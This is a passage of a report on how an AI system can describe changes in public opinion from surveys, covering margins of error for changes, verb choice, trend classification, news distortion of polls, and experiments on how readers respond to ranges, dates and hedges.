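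The table applies the formula to several comparisons. For Bangladesh, it uses only the people who gave an opinion in the earlier surveys (1,257 in 1996 and 1,355 in 2002, according to IHSN), but all 1,200 respondents from 2018.

| Comparison | Change | Margin, simple random samples | Margin, design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% to 51%, 1,000 people each | +3.0 points | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| 5% to 8%, 1,000 people each | +3.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
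| Support for army rule, 1996 to 2002 | +12.2 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Support for army rule, 2002 to 2018 | +20.0 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Support for army rule, 1996 to 2018 | +32.2 | 3.1 | 3.8 |

The first two rows show why a system can't use a fixed threshold such as 4 points. Poynter, an American journalism institute, advises reporters that a difference has to be larger to be statistically significant when results are close to 50%. A rise from 5% to 8% is significant, but one from 48% to 51% is not.

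The rise in Bangladesh is more than ten times its margin of error. Even with a design effect of 11, the figure implied by GAMAAN's Iranian survey, the margin would be only about 10 points. A 3-point change near 50% is much harder to detect. It would take more than 2,100 respondents in each survey, even with simple random samples.

Checking whether the two surveys' ranges overlap is a common shortcut, but it can miss a real change. If support rises from 46% to 51% with 1,000 respondents in each survey, the ranges are roughly 43–49% and 48–54%. These overlap, but the 5-point rise is larger than the 4.4-point margin of error for the change.

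Estimates of the change in a lead are even less precise than estimates of the change in a share. Pew Research Center gives an example in which a candidate's lead grows from 5 points to 8, and each lead has a margin of error of 6 points. Combining the two margins with the formula gives 6 × √2, or about 8.5 points, for the change in the lead, so chance could easily explain the apparent gain of 3 points.

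Passing the test doesn't prove that opinion has changed, because about one comparison in twenty will exceed its margin even when it hasn't. If opinion were stable, a system that searched a hundred survey questions for "what has changed in Bangladesh" would produce around five false alarms on average. It should therefore require a larger difference when it picks a question because opinion appears to have changed.

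The formula also assumes that errors other than sampling stayed the same. This is reasonable when one pollster uses one method, but less so when a telephone survey is followed by face-to-face interviews. In that case the system should say that the method changed, and it shouldn't say "rose" or "fell" if the difference only just exceeds its margin.

### Choosing the verb

Once the system has checked the surveys and calculated the margin, the wording can follow a short set of rules.

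| Evidence | Wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable surveys, later share higher by more than the margin | "Rose" | "Among Bangladeshis with an opinion, support for army rule rose from 7% in 1996 to 39% in 2018." |
| Comparable surveys, later share lower by more than the margin | "Fell" | "Among Bangladeshis with an opinion, the share who called army rule bad fell from 93% in 1996 to 61% in 2018." |
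| Comparable surveys, difference within the margin | "No clear change" | "Support was 48% in the first survey and 51% in the second, too small a difference to show a change." |
| At least three comparable surveys, with a clear move and a clear return | "Fell and then recovered", or the reverse | "The share who thought Bangladesh was heading in the right direction fell from 75% in April 2017 to 62% in May 2018 and was 76% in September 2019." |
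| Different question, options, population or method | "Cannot be compared" | "The two surveys asked different questions about the army, so they don't show whether opinion changed." |

The figures in the fourth row come from IRI's surveys. With only 1,000 respondents in each, the fall and the recovery would both have had a margin of error of about 4 points, so neither is likely to be due to chance. Someone who compared only the first and last surveys would have missed both.

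"No clear change" doesn't mean that opinion stayed the same. In the example of 48% and 51%, the true change could be from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 7.4, counting sampling error alone. "Opinion has remained stable" is a stronger claim, and the system should make it only when the whole range is narrow. If two surveys of 10,000 people each found 48% and 49%, the range would run from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of 2.4, and the system could fairly say that opinion "changed little".

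With large samples, writers may be tempted to overstate small changes. If each survey has 10,000 people, a 2-point rise near 50% is clear but still small. Verbs such as "surged" and "collapsed" make a change sound large, and they also suggest speed, which two surveys sixteen years apart can't show. It is better to write "rose" or "fell" and give the percentages and years.

The verb can also depend on whether the percentage covers all respondents or only those with an opinion. Between 1996 and 2002, opposition to army rule in Bangladesh clearly fell among those with an opinion, but it fell by only 3.7 points among all respondents. The margin of error for that 3.7-point drop is 3.1 points with simple random samples and 3.8 points with a design effect of 1.5. Since both surveys used clustered samples, "no clear change" is the safer description of opposition among all adults. Support for army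 rule clearly rose in both groups.

### What two dates can show

Two surveys can show that opinion differed between two dates, but not how it moved in between or whether it was still moving at the end. Surveys from 1996 and 2018 can support the statement "Support for army rule was higher in 2018 than in 1996", and "rose between 1996 and 2018" is acceptable shorthand. "Support for army rule is rising" is a claim about the present, which a survey from 2018 can't support.

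The 2002 survey adds a third date, but it leaves a gap of sixteen years before the last one. Support could have climbed steadily, or it could have jumped to 50% around the time of the military-backed government of 2007 and then fallen back to 39%, in which case it was declining by the 2018 survey. The WVS would show the same three figures either way. Daryani and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis could miss any number of changes between surveys.

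An answer should never project a trend past the last survey, either to the present or into the future. If a user asks where opinion is heading, the system can describe past changes and say that they don't determine the next one.

More surveys can also reveal changes too small to detect from one survey to the next. StatsChat's *When a dog bites a man, that's not news* (2012), a post on a New Zealand statistics blog, points out that percentages vary slightly between polls even when nothing is changing, and advises against basing a headline on a difference much below the margin of error. But if four surveys of 1,000 people find 44%, 46%, 48% and 50%, the 6-point difference between the first and last exceeds the 4.4-point margin of error for a change between two surveys, even though none of the 2-point steps does.

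The apparent direction of change also depends on which survey the comparison starts from. An unusually low result is often low partly by chance, so the next survey will tend to be higher even if opinion hasn't moved. A system that starts from the lowest point in a series will therefore sometimes report a recovery that never happened. It should start from the earliest comparable survey, or the one the user asks about, and list the others.

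### Classifying a longer series

When a country has three or more surveys, a program can check whether opinion moved in one direction, reversed or hardly changed. Daryani and colleagues needed such a check for the 40 countries in their test of language models, to identify which real changes the models should have reproduced. They treated each country's successive positions on the Inglehart–Welzel map of values as a path.

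The main measure is a straightness index, the distance between the first and last positions divided by the total length of the path. If a country moves 0.3 units one way and then 0.2 units straight back, it has travelled 0.5 units but is 0.1 units from where it started, so its index is 0.2. A country that never changes direction has an index of 1.

A path with only two points always has an index of 1 because it cannot change direction. Two surveys therefore cannot show a reversal, and Daryani and colleagues included only countries with at least three surveys.

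Sampling error can also bend a path. To allow for it, the researchers resampled the respondents in each survey, drawing people at random from the original sample so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. They recalculated the whole path each time, repeated this 2,000 times, and obtained a range of plausible values for the index. They then applied these rules:

- If the path was shorter than 0.13 units per decade, they classed the country as stable.
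- If the whole range for the index was below 0.5, they classed it as a possible reversal.
- If the whole range was above 0.7, they classed it as directional, meaning that it had moved in a clear direction.
- In all other cases, they classed it as ambiguous.

The length of the path has to come first because small random movements also produce a low index. A share that goes from 50% to 51% and back has an index of 0, but that movement is too small to call a reversal of opinion.

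The rules identified seven possible reversals, which Daryani and colleagues checked in two more ways. Each path had to turn back sharply rather than sideways, and all seven did. Each path also had to bend on a separately constructed measure of values. Vietnam's path was almost perfectly straight on that measure, with an index of 0.97, so they moved it to the ambiguous group.

| Class | Countries | Examples |
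|---|---|---|
| Clear direction | 10 | Germany, Brazil, Turkey |
| Reversal | 6 | India, Japan, Zimbabwe |
| Stable | 4 | Russia, Colombia |
| Ambiguous | 20 | United States, China, Nigeria, Vietnam |

Half of the countries fell into the ambiguous group, although most of their surveys had at least 1,000 respondents. Values in all 20 of these countries moved by more than the minimum, but the surveys didn't show whether they had kept moving in one direction or turned back. An answer about such a country could say that values "shifted between surveys without a clear overall direction".

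Some of the classes depend heavily on the researchers' cut-offs. Germany only just counts as directional, because its range starts at about 0.71, and Japan only just counts as a reversal, because its range ends just below 0.50. The minimum length matters even more. If it were 0.10 units per decade, only Colombia and the Philippines would be stable, but at 0.16, at least twelve countries would be, including Brazil and Japan. The researchers fixed the cut-offs for straightness before calculating the ranges, so they could not pick the values that gave the neatest result. A builder should do the same, and store the index and its range so that users can see when a case is borderline.

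The index also works for a single survey question, where the path can only go up or down. For army rule in Bangladesh it is 1, because support rose both times. For IRI's three surveys from 2017 to 2019 it is 1 ÷ 27, or about 0.04, because the share fell by 13 points and rose by 14. A builder would need a different minimum length, since 0.13 units on the map has no equivalent in percentage points.

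### How news coverage turns noise into change

A system that learns about opinion from news articles will find far more change than the surveys contain. In *Transforming Stability into Change*, Larsen and Fazekas (2019) collected all 487 voting-intention polls that eight regular polling firms conducted in Denmark between the 2011 election and the 2015 campaign, including polls that no one reported. In 82% of the polls, none of the eight parties had a statistically significant change in support since the same firm's previous poll.

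Some of the other 18% may not reflect real changes. If nobody had changed their mind and the parties' results were independent of one another, testing eight parties with a 5% risk of a false alarm for each would still show at least one "significant" change in roughly a third of polls.

Larsen and Fazekas then examined 4,147 articles about these polls from nine newspapers and two broadcasters. Research assistants coded several hundred by hand, and a program trained on their decisions classified the rest. The titles of 58% of the articles mentioned a party or bloc gaining or losing support, and 86% of the articles did not mention statistical uncertainty.

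Some of those titles may have been right. A title could describe a decline over many months, while the significance test covered only the change since the firm's previous poll. The program also made mistakes; its classifications matched a person's for about 84% of titles. But titles mentioned change about as often when a poll had moved little as when it had moved a lot, which would be surprising if journalists were mainly responding to real shifts.

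News outlets made the problem worse by giving more coverage to polls that showed larger changes. Larsen and Fazekas measured change by adding up the sizes of all the parties' gains and losses and dividing by two. A poll with a fairly large change of 4.9 points received about 9.4 articles, compared with 5.7 for a poll with a change of 1.8 points. The same pattern appeared among polls in which no party's change was statistically significant. Articles about polls with larger changes also quoted more politicians and experts and were less likely to mention uncertainty.

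In *News Reporting of Opinion Polls*, Bhatti and Pedersen (2016) examined whether Danish journalists' claims about differences in party support were statistically justified. Larsen and Fazekas list this among several studies that found journalists misinterpreting changes between polls. In the Dutch election coverage discussed earlier, 65% of claims about change were wrong. The University of Gothenburg's *Media's coverage of opinion polls significant* describes a thesis that found that Swedish media failed to explain statistical uncertainty.

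These choices affect what a chatbot finds when it searches the news. In May 2012, one Danish poll put the Social Democrats at a record low of 16.9%, and 131 articles covered it. Another 75 polls received no coverage. A search for "support for the Social Democrats" in that archive would return the low result repeatedly, and a model might treat the repetition as confirmation, even though all 131 articles reported the same poll.

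The system should therefore count surveys instead of articles. It can use a news story to find a poll, then look up the pollster's complete series and compare the results itself. If it can't find the series, it should report the single result and leave out the journalist's "up" or "down". These studies cover election polls, which appear every few weeks. A values survey that appears every few years leaves more time for real change between results, so news reports about it may be less misleading, but none of these studies tested that.

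### Series pooled from many surveys

Some researchers fill the gaps between surveys by combining many of them into one series. They treat an attitude such as support for democracy as a latent variable, meaning one they can't observe directly and have to infer from people's answers to various questions. A statistical model estimates how readily people agree with each question and uses this to put the results on a common scale. It then produces a best estimate for every country and year, with a range around it that is wider where there are few surveys.

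When the best estimates form a neat line, it is easy to forget the range of uncertainty around them. *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty* (Tai, Hu and Solt, 2022) illustrates the problem by re-examining two 2020 papers that used only the best estimates. Their author, the political scientist Christopher Claassen, had pooled 3,716 national results from 1,376 surveys. One paper concluded that public support helps democracy survive, and the other that support falls when a country becomes more democratic and rises when democracy erodes.

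Tai and colleagues kept Claassen's statistical models but replaced each best estimate with many plausible values from its range. They ran the analysis on these values and combined the results so that the final figures reflected the uncertainty in the series. Neither conclusion was still statistically significant. They then expanded the data to 4,905 results from 1,889 surveys. The ranges narrowed, but the estimated effect of public support on democracy moved closer to zero.

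Tai and colleagues write that both of Claassen's claims may well still be true. They also included the uncertainty in the measures of democracy and corruption, so uncertainty in the opinion estimates may not be the only reason the results lost significance. Both papers were about the relationship between opinion and democracy, which is harder to establish than whether opinion in one country went up or down. But a chatbot can make the same mistake when describing opinion in one country, if it reads two best estimates off the line and reports the difference as a change.

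Pooling also leaves the researchers with many decisions that affect the result. Tai, Hu and Solt (2024) published a correction under the same title after finding problems in their own data:

- Nineteen of the added surveys had samples biased towards towns, so they removed them.
- They had left out people who gave no answer, as if those people thought like everyone else. They now tried four different assumptions about their views.
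- Some surveys' weights had changed the apparent sample size, which made the results look more or less precise than they were. They rescaled the weights to prevent this.

Their conclusions stayed the same. But a related paper, *Revisiting the Evidence on Thermostatic Response to Democratic Change* (Hu, Tai and Solt, 2024), found that conclusions about the thermostat effect depended on subtle choices in how researchers coded the answers.

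An AI answer can use a pooled series for a broad question about a country with many surveys, provided it calls the figures estimates from a statistical model and gives their range. If the researchers have published the plausible values behind the range, the system can calculate the change in each set of values and check how often it is positive. A pooled series on support for democracy shouldn't replace a survey result on army rule, because the series combines several questions and its values aren't the share of people who gave any particular answer.

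### Changed minds and new generations

A population's opinion can change without any individual changing their mind. Older people die, younger people reach adulthood, and the two groups may hold different views. The WVS interviews a new sample each time, so its national percentages can't show how much of a change comes from this replacement of generations and how much from people changing their minds.

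Over 22 years, younger generations can replace a considerable share of a country's adults. Nearly everyone under 40 in the 2018 survey of Bangladesh had been too young for the 1996 survey. If they made up half of all adults in 2018 and support for army rule among the older half had stayed at 6.8%, support among the younger half would have to be about 71% to produce the national figure of 39%. A gap that large between generations is possible, but it seems likely that at least some older Bangladeshis changed their minds as well.

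A builder with the data files can check this by following a generation. People who were 18 or over in 1996 were about 40 or over in 2018, so the system can compare support among all respondents in 1996 with support among those aged 40 or over in 2018. If support in the 2018 group is still around 7%, new generations account for most of the rise. If it is close to 39%, opinion changed within the older generation. The comparison is imperfect because some of the original adults had died or moved abroad by 2018. The group aged 40 or over is also only part of the 2018 sample, so its result needs its own margin of error.

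Only a panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly, can show change within individuals. Guenther cites a study of nine panels by Kustov, Laaker and Reller (2021), which found that people's views on immigration barely changed over the years. Panels can also reveal changes that cancel out in national figures. If one person in ten switches from support to opposition and as many switch the other way, the national percentage stays the same.

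The wording should match the kind of survey. "Support among Bangladeshis rose" describes the population and is correct whatever the cause. "Bangladeshis have changed their minds about army rule" and "Bangladeshis have come to accept army rule" describe changes in individuals, but the WVS didn't follow the same people over time. The answer also shouldn't explain the rise by saying that younger people don't remember the military rule of 1975 to 1990. That may be part of the reason, but the system would first have to show that support rose mainly among the young.

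## What readers understand from hedged and dated figures

An AI answer might state that 39% (36–42%) of Bangladeshis with an opinion favoured army rule in 2018. The range and the year help only if readers take them into account. Readers may notice that a figure is uncertain, interpret the uncertainty correctly, trust the figure or its source more or less, or change their own view, but none of these guarantees another. For example, a reader might notice the range but think it means that opinion varied between 36% and 42%, or might understand it correctly and trust the survey less.

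Most experiments on this subject used figures about unemployment, migration or COVID-19. Their results are good evidence of how people react to a range after a number, but weaker evidence of how people read opinion surveys.

### Noticing that a figure is uncertain

The most detailed evidence comes from van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, participates read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of a range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the number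 could be somewhat higher or lower.

Participants then rated how uncertain the number was on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.14 for the estimate alone, 4.78 with the range and 5.82 with the vague statement. Both additions made the number seem less certain, but the vague statement did so much more, even though it contained less information than the range.

Adding a single hedging word did not make participants see a number as more uncertain. Van der Bles and colleagues tested "an estimated 116,000" in a text about a fall in unemployment and "around 101,000" in a text about migration.

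The BBC experiment used a real news article about the labour market, published on 15 October 2019. Each reader saw one of three versions at random, which said that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, to "an estimated 3.9%", or to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The average ratings of uncertainty were 3.31, 3.41 and 3.56, respectively. Only the version with the range scored clearly higher than the plain figure, and the difference was small.

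An AI answer that says "about four in ten" avoids false precision, but given these results, the word "about" probably won't make readers think of sampling error. Rounded shares may sound more approximate than "around 101,000" does, but none of these five experiments tested them.

Readers don't always notice a range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a test with 10,519 people in 12 countries in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% raised perceived uncertainty by only 0.17 points on a seven-point scale, while a vague statement raised it by 0.38.

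In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, adding a range made no detectable difference to how uncertain readers thought the number was. Those who read that about 555 people a day had died in the past week rated its uncertainty at 3.72, and those who also saw the range, 439 to 698, rated it at 3.70. With roughly 385 people per version, the difference has a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so the result is just compatible with the small effect in the 12 countries, but not with the rise of 0.64 in the 2020 experiment. A builder can expect many readers, but not all, to notice a range, and can't predict from these studies how many will.

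### Interpreting a range

Readers notice a range more easily than they judge what its width means. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues gave some participants a range for unemployment that was either the original width, half as wide or twice as wide. They also varied the vague statement, saying the number could be "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower. The size of the uncertainty had no statistically significant effect on how uncertain people thought the number was, but the result only just missed significance, so people may have responded to the size a little.

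The researchers suggest that participants couldn't tell whether a range was narrow or wide because they had nothing to compare it with. Kerr and colleagues showed some British participants a forecast of about 591 deaths a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081. These participants rated the forecast no more uncertain than did people who saw only the single number.

Readers may react in much the same way to a survey result of 39% whether it has a range of 36–42% and comes from 1,200 people or has a range of 31–47% and comes from 150. An answer about the smaller group should explain the difference, for example by adding "Only 150 people in this group took part, so the true share could be well above or below this."

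Numbers can still improve understanding when readers get some help or have some background. *Communicating Data Uncertainty* (Galvão and Mitchell, 2022) reports a two-wave online experiment on figures for British economic output. Most of the public already understood that these figures were uncertain, and stating the uncertainty in numbers brought people's expectations of how far the figures might be out closer to objective estimates. This measure shows whether people have the size of the error roughly right, which a rating from certain to uncertain does not, so the study is the best evidence here that numbers can improve interpretation as well as attract attention.

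Education may affect who benefits from seeing how uncertain a figure is. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a research review, describes small focus groups in which women looked at a graph of how much breast-cancer screening reduces deaths. A confidence interval, the range around an estimate, confused women in the less educated groups and reduced their trust in the information. Women in the more educated groups generally wanted it included. A few focus groups can't show how common this reaction is, but a public chatbot has both more and less educated users, and an average result across all of them would hide the confusion among the less educated.

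None of these experiments shows whether readers mistake a range for disagreement among respondents, because their figures were not about opinion. The chart experiments discussed earlier suggest that readers could make this mistake, so an answer that gives a range should call it "sampling error".

### Trust in the number and its source

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) note that some earlier research suggests people follow more confident advisers, while other research suggests they trust advisers who are open about uncertainty.

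According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants across several early studies of environmental health risks took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. An average effect close to zero can therefore hide opposite reactions among readers.

The newer experiments measured the average effect more precisely and separated trust in the number from trust in the people who produced it. The table shows how average ratings differed from those for a text that contained only the number.

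| Outcome and experiment | With a range | With a vague statement |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number, van der Bles and colleagues, first experiment | −0.21 (not significant) | −1.01 |
| Trust in the number, Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | −0.15 | −0.26 |
| Trust in the number, Kerr and colleagues, UK | +0.11 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Trust in the source, van der Bles and colleagues, first experiment | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.36 |
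| Trust in the source, Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.12 |
| Trust in the source, Kerr and colleagues, UK | No significant effect | No significant effect |

When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four online experiments, they found that a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while a vague statement of uncertainty reduced it by 0.55. The range had no measurable effect on trust in the source. These studies therefore give builders little reason to fear that ranges will drive users away, and more reason to worry about adding "this figure is uncertain" to every answer.

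The exact format may matter too. In their third and fourth experiments, van der Bles and colleagues compared several ways of writing the uncertainty around unemployment and migration figures. The next table adapts these formats to survey figures.

| Wording for a survey result | Did the tested version make the number seem more uncertain? | Did trust in the number fall? |
|---|---|---|
| "39% (between 36% and 42%)" | Yes, in both experiments | Not clearly in either |
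| "39% (±3 points)" | Yes, in both | Yes for unemployment, not clearly for migration |
| "Between 36% and 42%" | Yes (unemployment only) | Yes |
| "An estimated 39%" or "around 39%" | No | No |
| "39%, but it could be higher or lower" | Yes, in both | Yes, in both |

The first wording did best because readers noticed the uncertainty without clearly losing trust. Its advantage over the second is not firmly established, because the unemployment experiment had only about 150 people per version. The measured fall in trust was 0.10 points for the range, but the true fall could have been as large as the roughly 0.5 points measured for the "±" version. The range was also very wide, at 116,000 plus or minus 99,000.

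On moral and political questions that divide readers, people might use a range as a reason to dismiss a result they dislike. The migration experiment tested this with a national sample of about 1,050 people in the UK. Those with positive attitudes to immigration trusted the migration figure more in every version. But the wording changed trust by about the same amount among supporters and opponents of immigration, so opponents didn't use the range as an extra reason to reject the number.

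On the BBC site, showing the range did not lower readers' trust in the number or in the statisticians. These readers had chosen to take part and already trusted the statisticians (5.28 out of 7 on average), so the result may not apply to people who are suspicious of official figures or chatbots.

Kerr and colleagues found that giving a range affected trust similarly in most of the 12 countries, though trust fell more in South Korea. The countries were mainly rich, and none was in South Asia or Africa, so users in Bangladesh may react differently, especially if all they know about the survey is that it is a foreign organisation's description of their country.

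Van der Bles and colleagues argue that people who had assumed a figure was exact are right to trust it less once they learn that it isn't. A builder should therefore aim for trust that matches the quality of the survey. This is harder to achieve than high trust because readers have trouble judging the width of a range.

### When margins change how people vote

Krause and Gahn argue in *How powerful are polls in influencing election outcomes?* that reporting margins of error can change how people vote. Voters may have a practical reason to care about these margins, because if a poll exaggerates the gap between two parties, a voter may wrongly conclude that the contest is over. By contrast, few chatbot users will change their mind about army rule because a survey has a margin of error.

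In July and August 2021, a survey experiment in Germany showed just over 3,000 people a poll in which the centre-right CDU/CSU led the Greens by either 3 or 8 points. The graph either included margins of error or left them out, and a sentence below it described the parties as almost tied or the CDU/CSU as clearly ahead. Researchers randomly assigned each participant one of the eight combinations. Participants then rated how likely they were to vote for each of six parties.

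Margins of error had a consistent effect only when both the lead was 3 points and the text called the parties almost tied. In that case, they raised the share of right-leaning voters who intended to vote for the CDU/CSU by 14 percentage points and the share of left-leaning voters who intended to vote for the Greens by 11 points. These voters may have wanted the largest party on their own side to come first and lead the next government. The margins didn't reduce the polls' credibility.

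The versions with margins of error showed them in the graph and also discussed them in the text below, so the comparison can't separate the effect of showing the margins from the effect of explaining them. The groups of left-leaning and right-leaning voters were fairly small once divided among eight versions. People also rated the parties immediately after looking at the poll for at least 15 seconds, whereas voters in the middle of a campaign see a poll among much other information.

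In *Should We or Should We Not Include Confidence Intervals*, Daoust and Bastien (2021) showed people a projection of total COVID-19 deaths, with or without confidence intervals drawn on a graph. The intervals changed neither how reliable people thought the projection was nor how much they supported public health measures. This can reassure a builder that intervals are harmless, but it also suggests that readers may ignore them.

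The two experiments covered different subjects, so they can't prove that the explanation in words caused the difference in their results. Still, the results are consistent with the finding that readers struggle to judge how wide a range is. An AI comparing two surveys should therefore tell users whether the gap between them shows a change, rather than expect users to work this out from two margins of error.

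A sentence of interpretation can also mislead. In the German experiment, some versions said the parties were almost tied despite an 8-point lead, because the margins of error allowed for a much smaller one. These versions also seemed to sway some voters, although the result depended on how the researchers measured voting intentions. If a model writes the interpretation freely, readers may follow it even when it conflicts with the numbers beside it. The software should check that sentence as carefully as the percentage.

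### Hedges from an AI system

When information comes from a chatbot, researchers usually study whether people act on it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice to follow advice. Good reliance means accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. A hedge that makes people more cautious about every answer doesn't achieve this.

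Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) used a puzzle to test how people respond to an AI's hedges in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. A person can see the target pattern and tells an AI which piece to place, but only the AI can see the 24 available pieces. If the person asks for "the pink piece" and there are two, the AI may pick the wrong one. The researchers showed 210 people in the UK recorded exchanges of this kind and asked what they would do after each reply. Choosing to proceed counted as accepting the AI's move. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

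| What participants received | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the AI's board | 65% | 30% |

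With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. The precise description helped considerably even without a hedge, because people could compare the chosen piece with the one they had wanted. Similarly, a user who asked about army rule doesn't know the correct percentage but can see that "confidence in the armed forces" is a different question. Naming the survey question in the answer may therefore help users catch some retrieval errors that a general warning would not.

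In the third row, acceptance of the wrong moves that carried a hedge fell from 59% to 34%. The hedges worked because the researchers knew which moves were wrong and hedged only those, which no real system can do.

The fourth row describes a system closer to what a developer could build. The AI added a hedge whenever its estimates were spread over many pieces. Acceptance of hedged wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, which was not statistically significant. Acceptance of correct moves with an unnecessary hedge fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the missing hedge as reassurance. Poelitz and colleagues didn't test the last two differences for statistical significance.

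A model's uncertainty might still guide a useful hedge, despite this failure. On the moves in this study, the uncertainty signal was no better than chance at separating right from wrong, so it could hardly have helped anyone. It did somewhat better across a larger set of moves. The participants also judged recordings instead of working with the AI themselves, and misplacing a puzzle piece is a very different error from giving the wrong year for a survey.

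The result still supports basing warnings on the survey record. A program can establish that a sample has 150 people, that the interviews took place in 2018 or that the fieldwork date is missing, without asking the model to rate its confidence. Warnings based on those facts will appear more reliably on the figures that need them than warnings based on a weak signal. Unnecessary warnings could make users reject sound results.

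The wording and placement of hedges also affect people in ways that don't improve their decisions. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" lowered users' confidence and made them accept fewer answers. They also cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025) on the need to communicate even accurate estimates of uncertainty effectively. For a survey figure, "I'm not sure" would be vague and misleading, because there may be little doubt about what the survey found even though the survey itself is imprecise or old.

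*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared showing uncertainty for tokens (words or parts of words), for the relations stated in an answer, and for the answer as a whole. Marking tokens made people agree with the AI more often. Marking relations or the whole answer lowered their confidence in their own final answers. Marking relations also led people to click fewer links and search the web less, but not to agree with the AI more often. They may have treated the display as a substitute for checking.

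That is a problem for a design that keeps some facts about a survey behind a link. A range in the sentence could make users feel that the system has already dealt with uncertainty, so fewer would open the linked page that mentions excluded districts or a changed question. The experiment didn't use survey answers, but it is another reason to put any fact that could change the conclusion in the sentence itself.

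Links can affect trust even when nobody clicks them. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust when the cited source only weakly supports the answer. An answer that credits an opinion figure to the wrong survey may therefore be more convincing than one without a source.

### Telling people that opinion is changing

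A true statement about change can influence its readers. *Shifting norms, static behaviour*, a paper on meat consumption, distinguishes static messages, which describe what people do now ("some people currently limit eating meat"), from dynamic messages, which describe a trend ("more and more people are limiting eating meat"). People tend to go along with a majority, so a static message about a minority may discourage the behaviour it describes, while a dynamic message can encourage it even when the group is still small.

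Sparkman and Walton (2017) tested dynamic messages in a series of online studies. Several studies have found that such messages increase people's interest in eating less meat, but people may not change what they eat, as the title of *Shifting norms, static behaviour* suggests.

The two kinds of message correspond to two accurate answers about Bangladesh. "In 2018, 39% favoured army rule" describes a minority, while "Support for army rule rose from 7% in 1996 to 39% in 2018" describes a trend. If political opinions respond to such messages as interest in eating less meat does, the second answer could make army rule seem more acceptable. This is a possibility rather than a finding, because people may be open to eating less meat for reasons of health or cost, whereas their views on who should govern may be much more settled.

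Barnfield (2023), in *Momentum in the polls raises electoral expectations*, found that voters expect a party to do better when polls indicate that its support has increased. That expectation need not affect their own vote. However, research from the Netherlands, Denmark and Germany, mentioned in The Conversation, suggests that some people support a party because it is becoming more popular, which researchers call a dynamic bandwagon effect. Dahlgaard et al., in *How election polls shape voting behaviour*, likewise raise the possibility that polls both record a candidate's gains and draw more voters to that candidate. Other researchers doubt that polls have much effect on election results.

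A question about army rule or abortion has no winner, so people can't back the winning side or vote tactically. They may still treat a trend as a sign of what others now consider reasonable. In the experiment with Reddit users' moral judgements discussed earlier, learning how many people agreed made some participants change their verdict or their confidence, though they saw a single percentage, not a trend.

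All of this is a reason to describe a real change in neutral wording, not to leave it out when a user asks about it. "More and more Bangladeshis support army rule" is worded like the messages psychologists design to persuade people. A sentence with both years, both percentages and the size of the opposing side reports the same trend but lets readers judge it: "Among Bangladeshis with an opinion, support rose from 7% in 1996 to 39% in 2018, when 61% called army rule bad."

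If a model describes a 3-point difference within the margin of error as "growing support", it misinforms readers about the survey. It could also raise their expectations for a view that had not gained support, and perhaps win it some. Nobody can estimate how large this harm would be, because the effect of momentum on people's own opinions is uncertain.

### What these results imply for a dated statement

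None of the experiments described here tested what people conclude about opinion today from a figure given with its fieldwork date. The main recommendation for old surveys, to put the date in the sentence, therefore has no direct evidence from readers' behaviour. The other results support some inferences, some more strongly than others.

The second study by Kerr and colleagues comes closest to testing how the time a figure refers to affects readers. It included a figure for deaths in the past week and a forecast for the coming week. When neither had a range or a warning, people rated the forecast as slightly more uncertain (3.99) than the past week's figure (3.72). Readers seem to pay some attention to the time a figure refers to. However, the two texts also contained different numbers, and the forecast was described as "expected", so time alone may not explain the gap. Neither text used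 a figure that was years old.

Giving a date is unlikely to reduce trust much. A date is specific, like a range, and trust fell in these experiments mainly when statements were vague. Kerr and colleagues also cite an experiment in which telling people that an estimate of British economic output was likely to be revised had no effect on their trust in its source. But a survey's age is a different kind of uncertainty from the possible error in a number. Van der Bles and colleagues tested only statements about possible error, and they call for research on how people react to information about the quality of the evidence. It is therefore reasonable to infer that a date does little harm to trust, but the evidence is indirect.

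A year alone may not make readers cautious. People who noticed a range often failed to take its width into account, and they may read "in 2018" in the same way, without considering that eight years is a long time for this question. In the experiment on scientific claims discussed earlier, laypeople still applied past-tense conclusions quite widely. A sentence that explains why the date matters, such as "The interviews took place six years before the government fell", gives readers the comparison that a bare year lacks. The German election experiment offers some support for this, because margins of error had a consistent effect only alongside a sentence that drew the right conclusion from them.

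The same reasoning supports the earlier advice against a general notice that "opinions may have changed". Such a notice resembles the vague statements that reduced people's trust in a number without telling them how wrong it might be.

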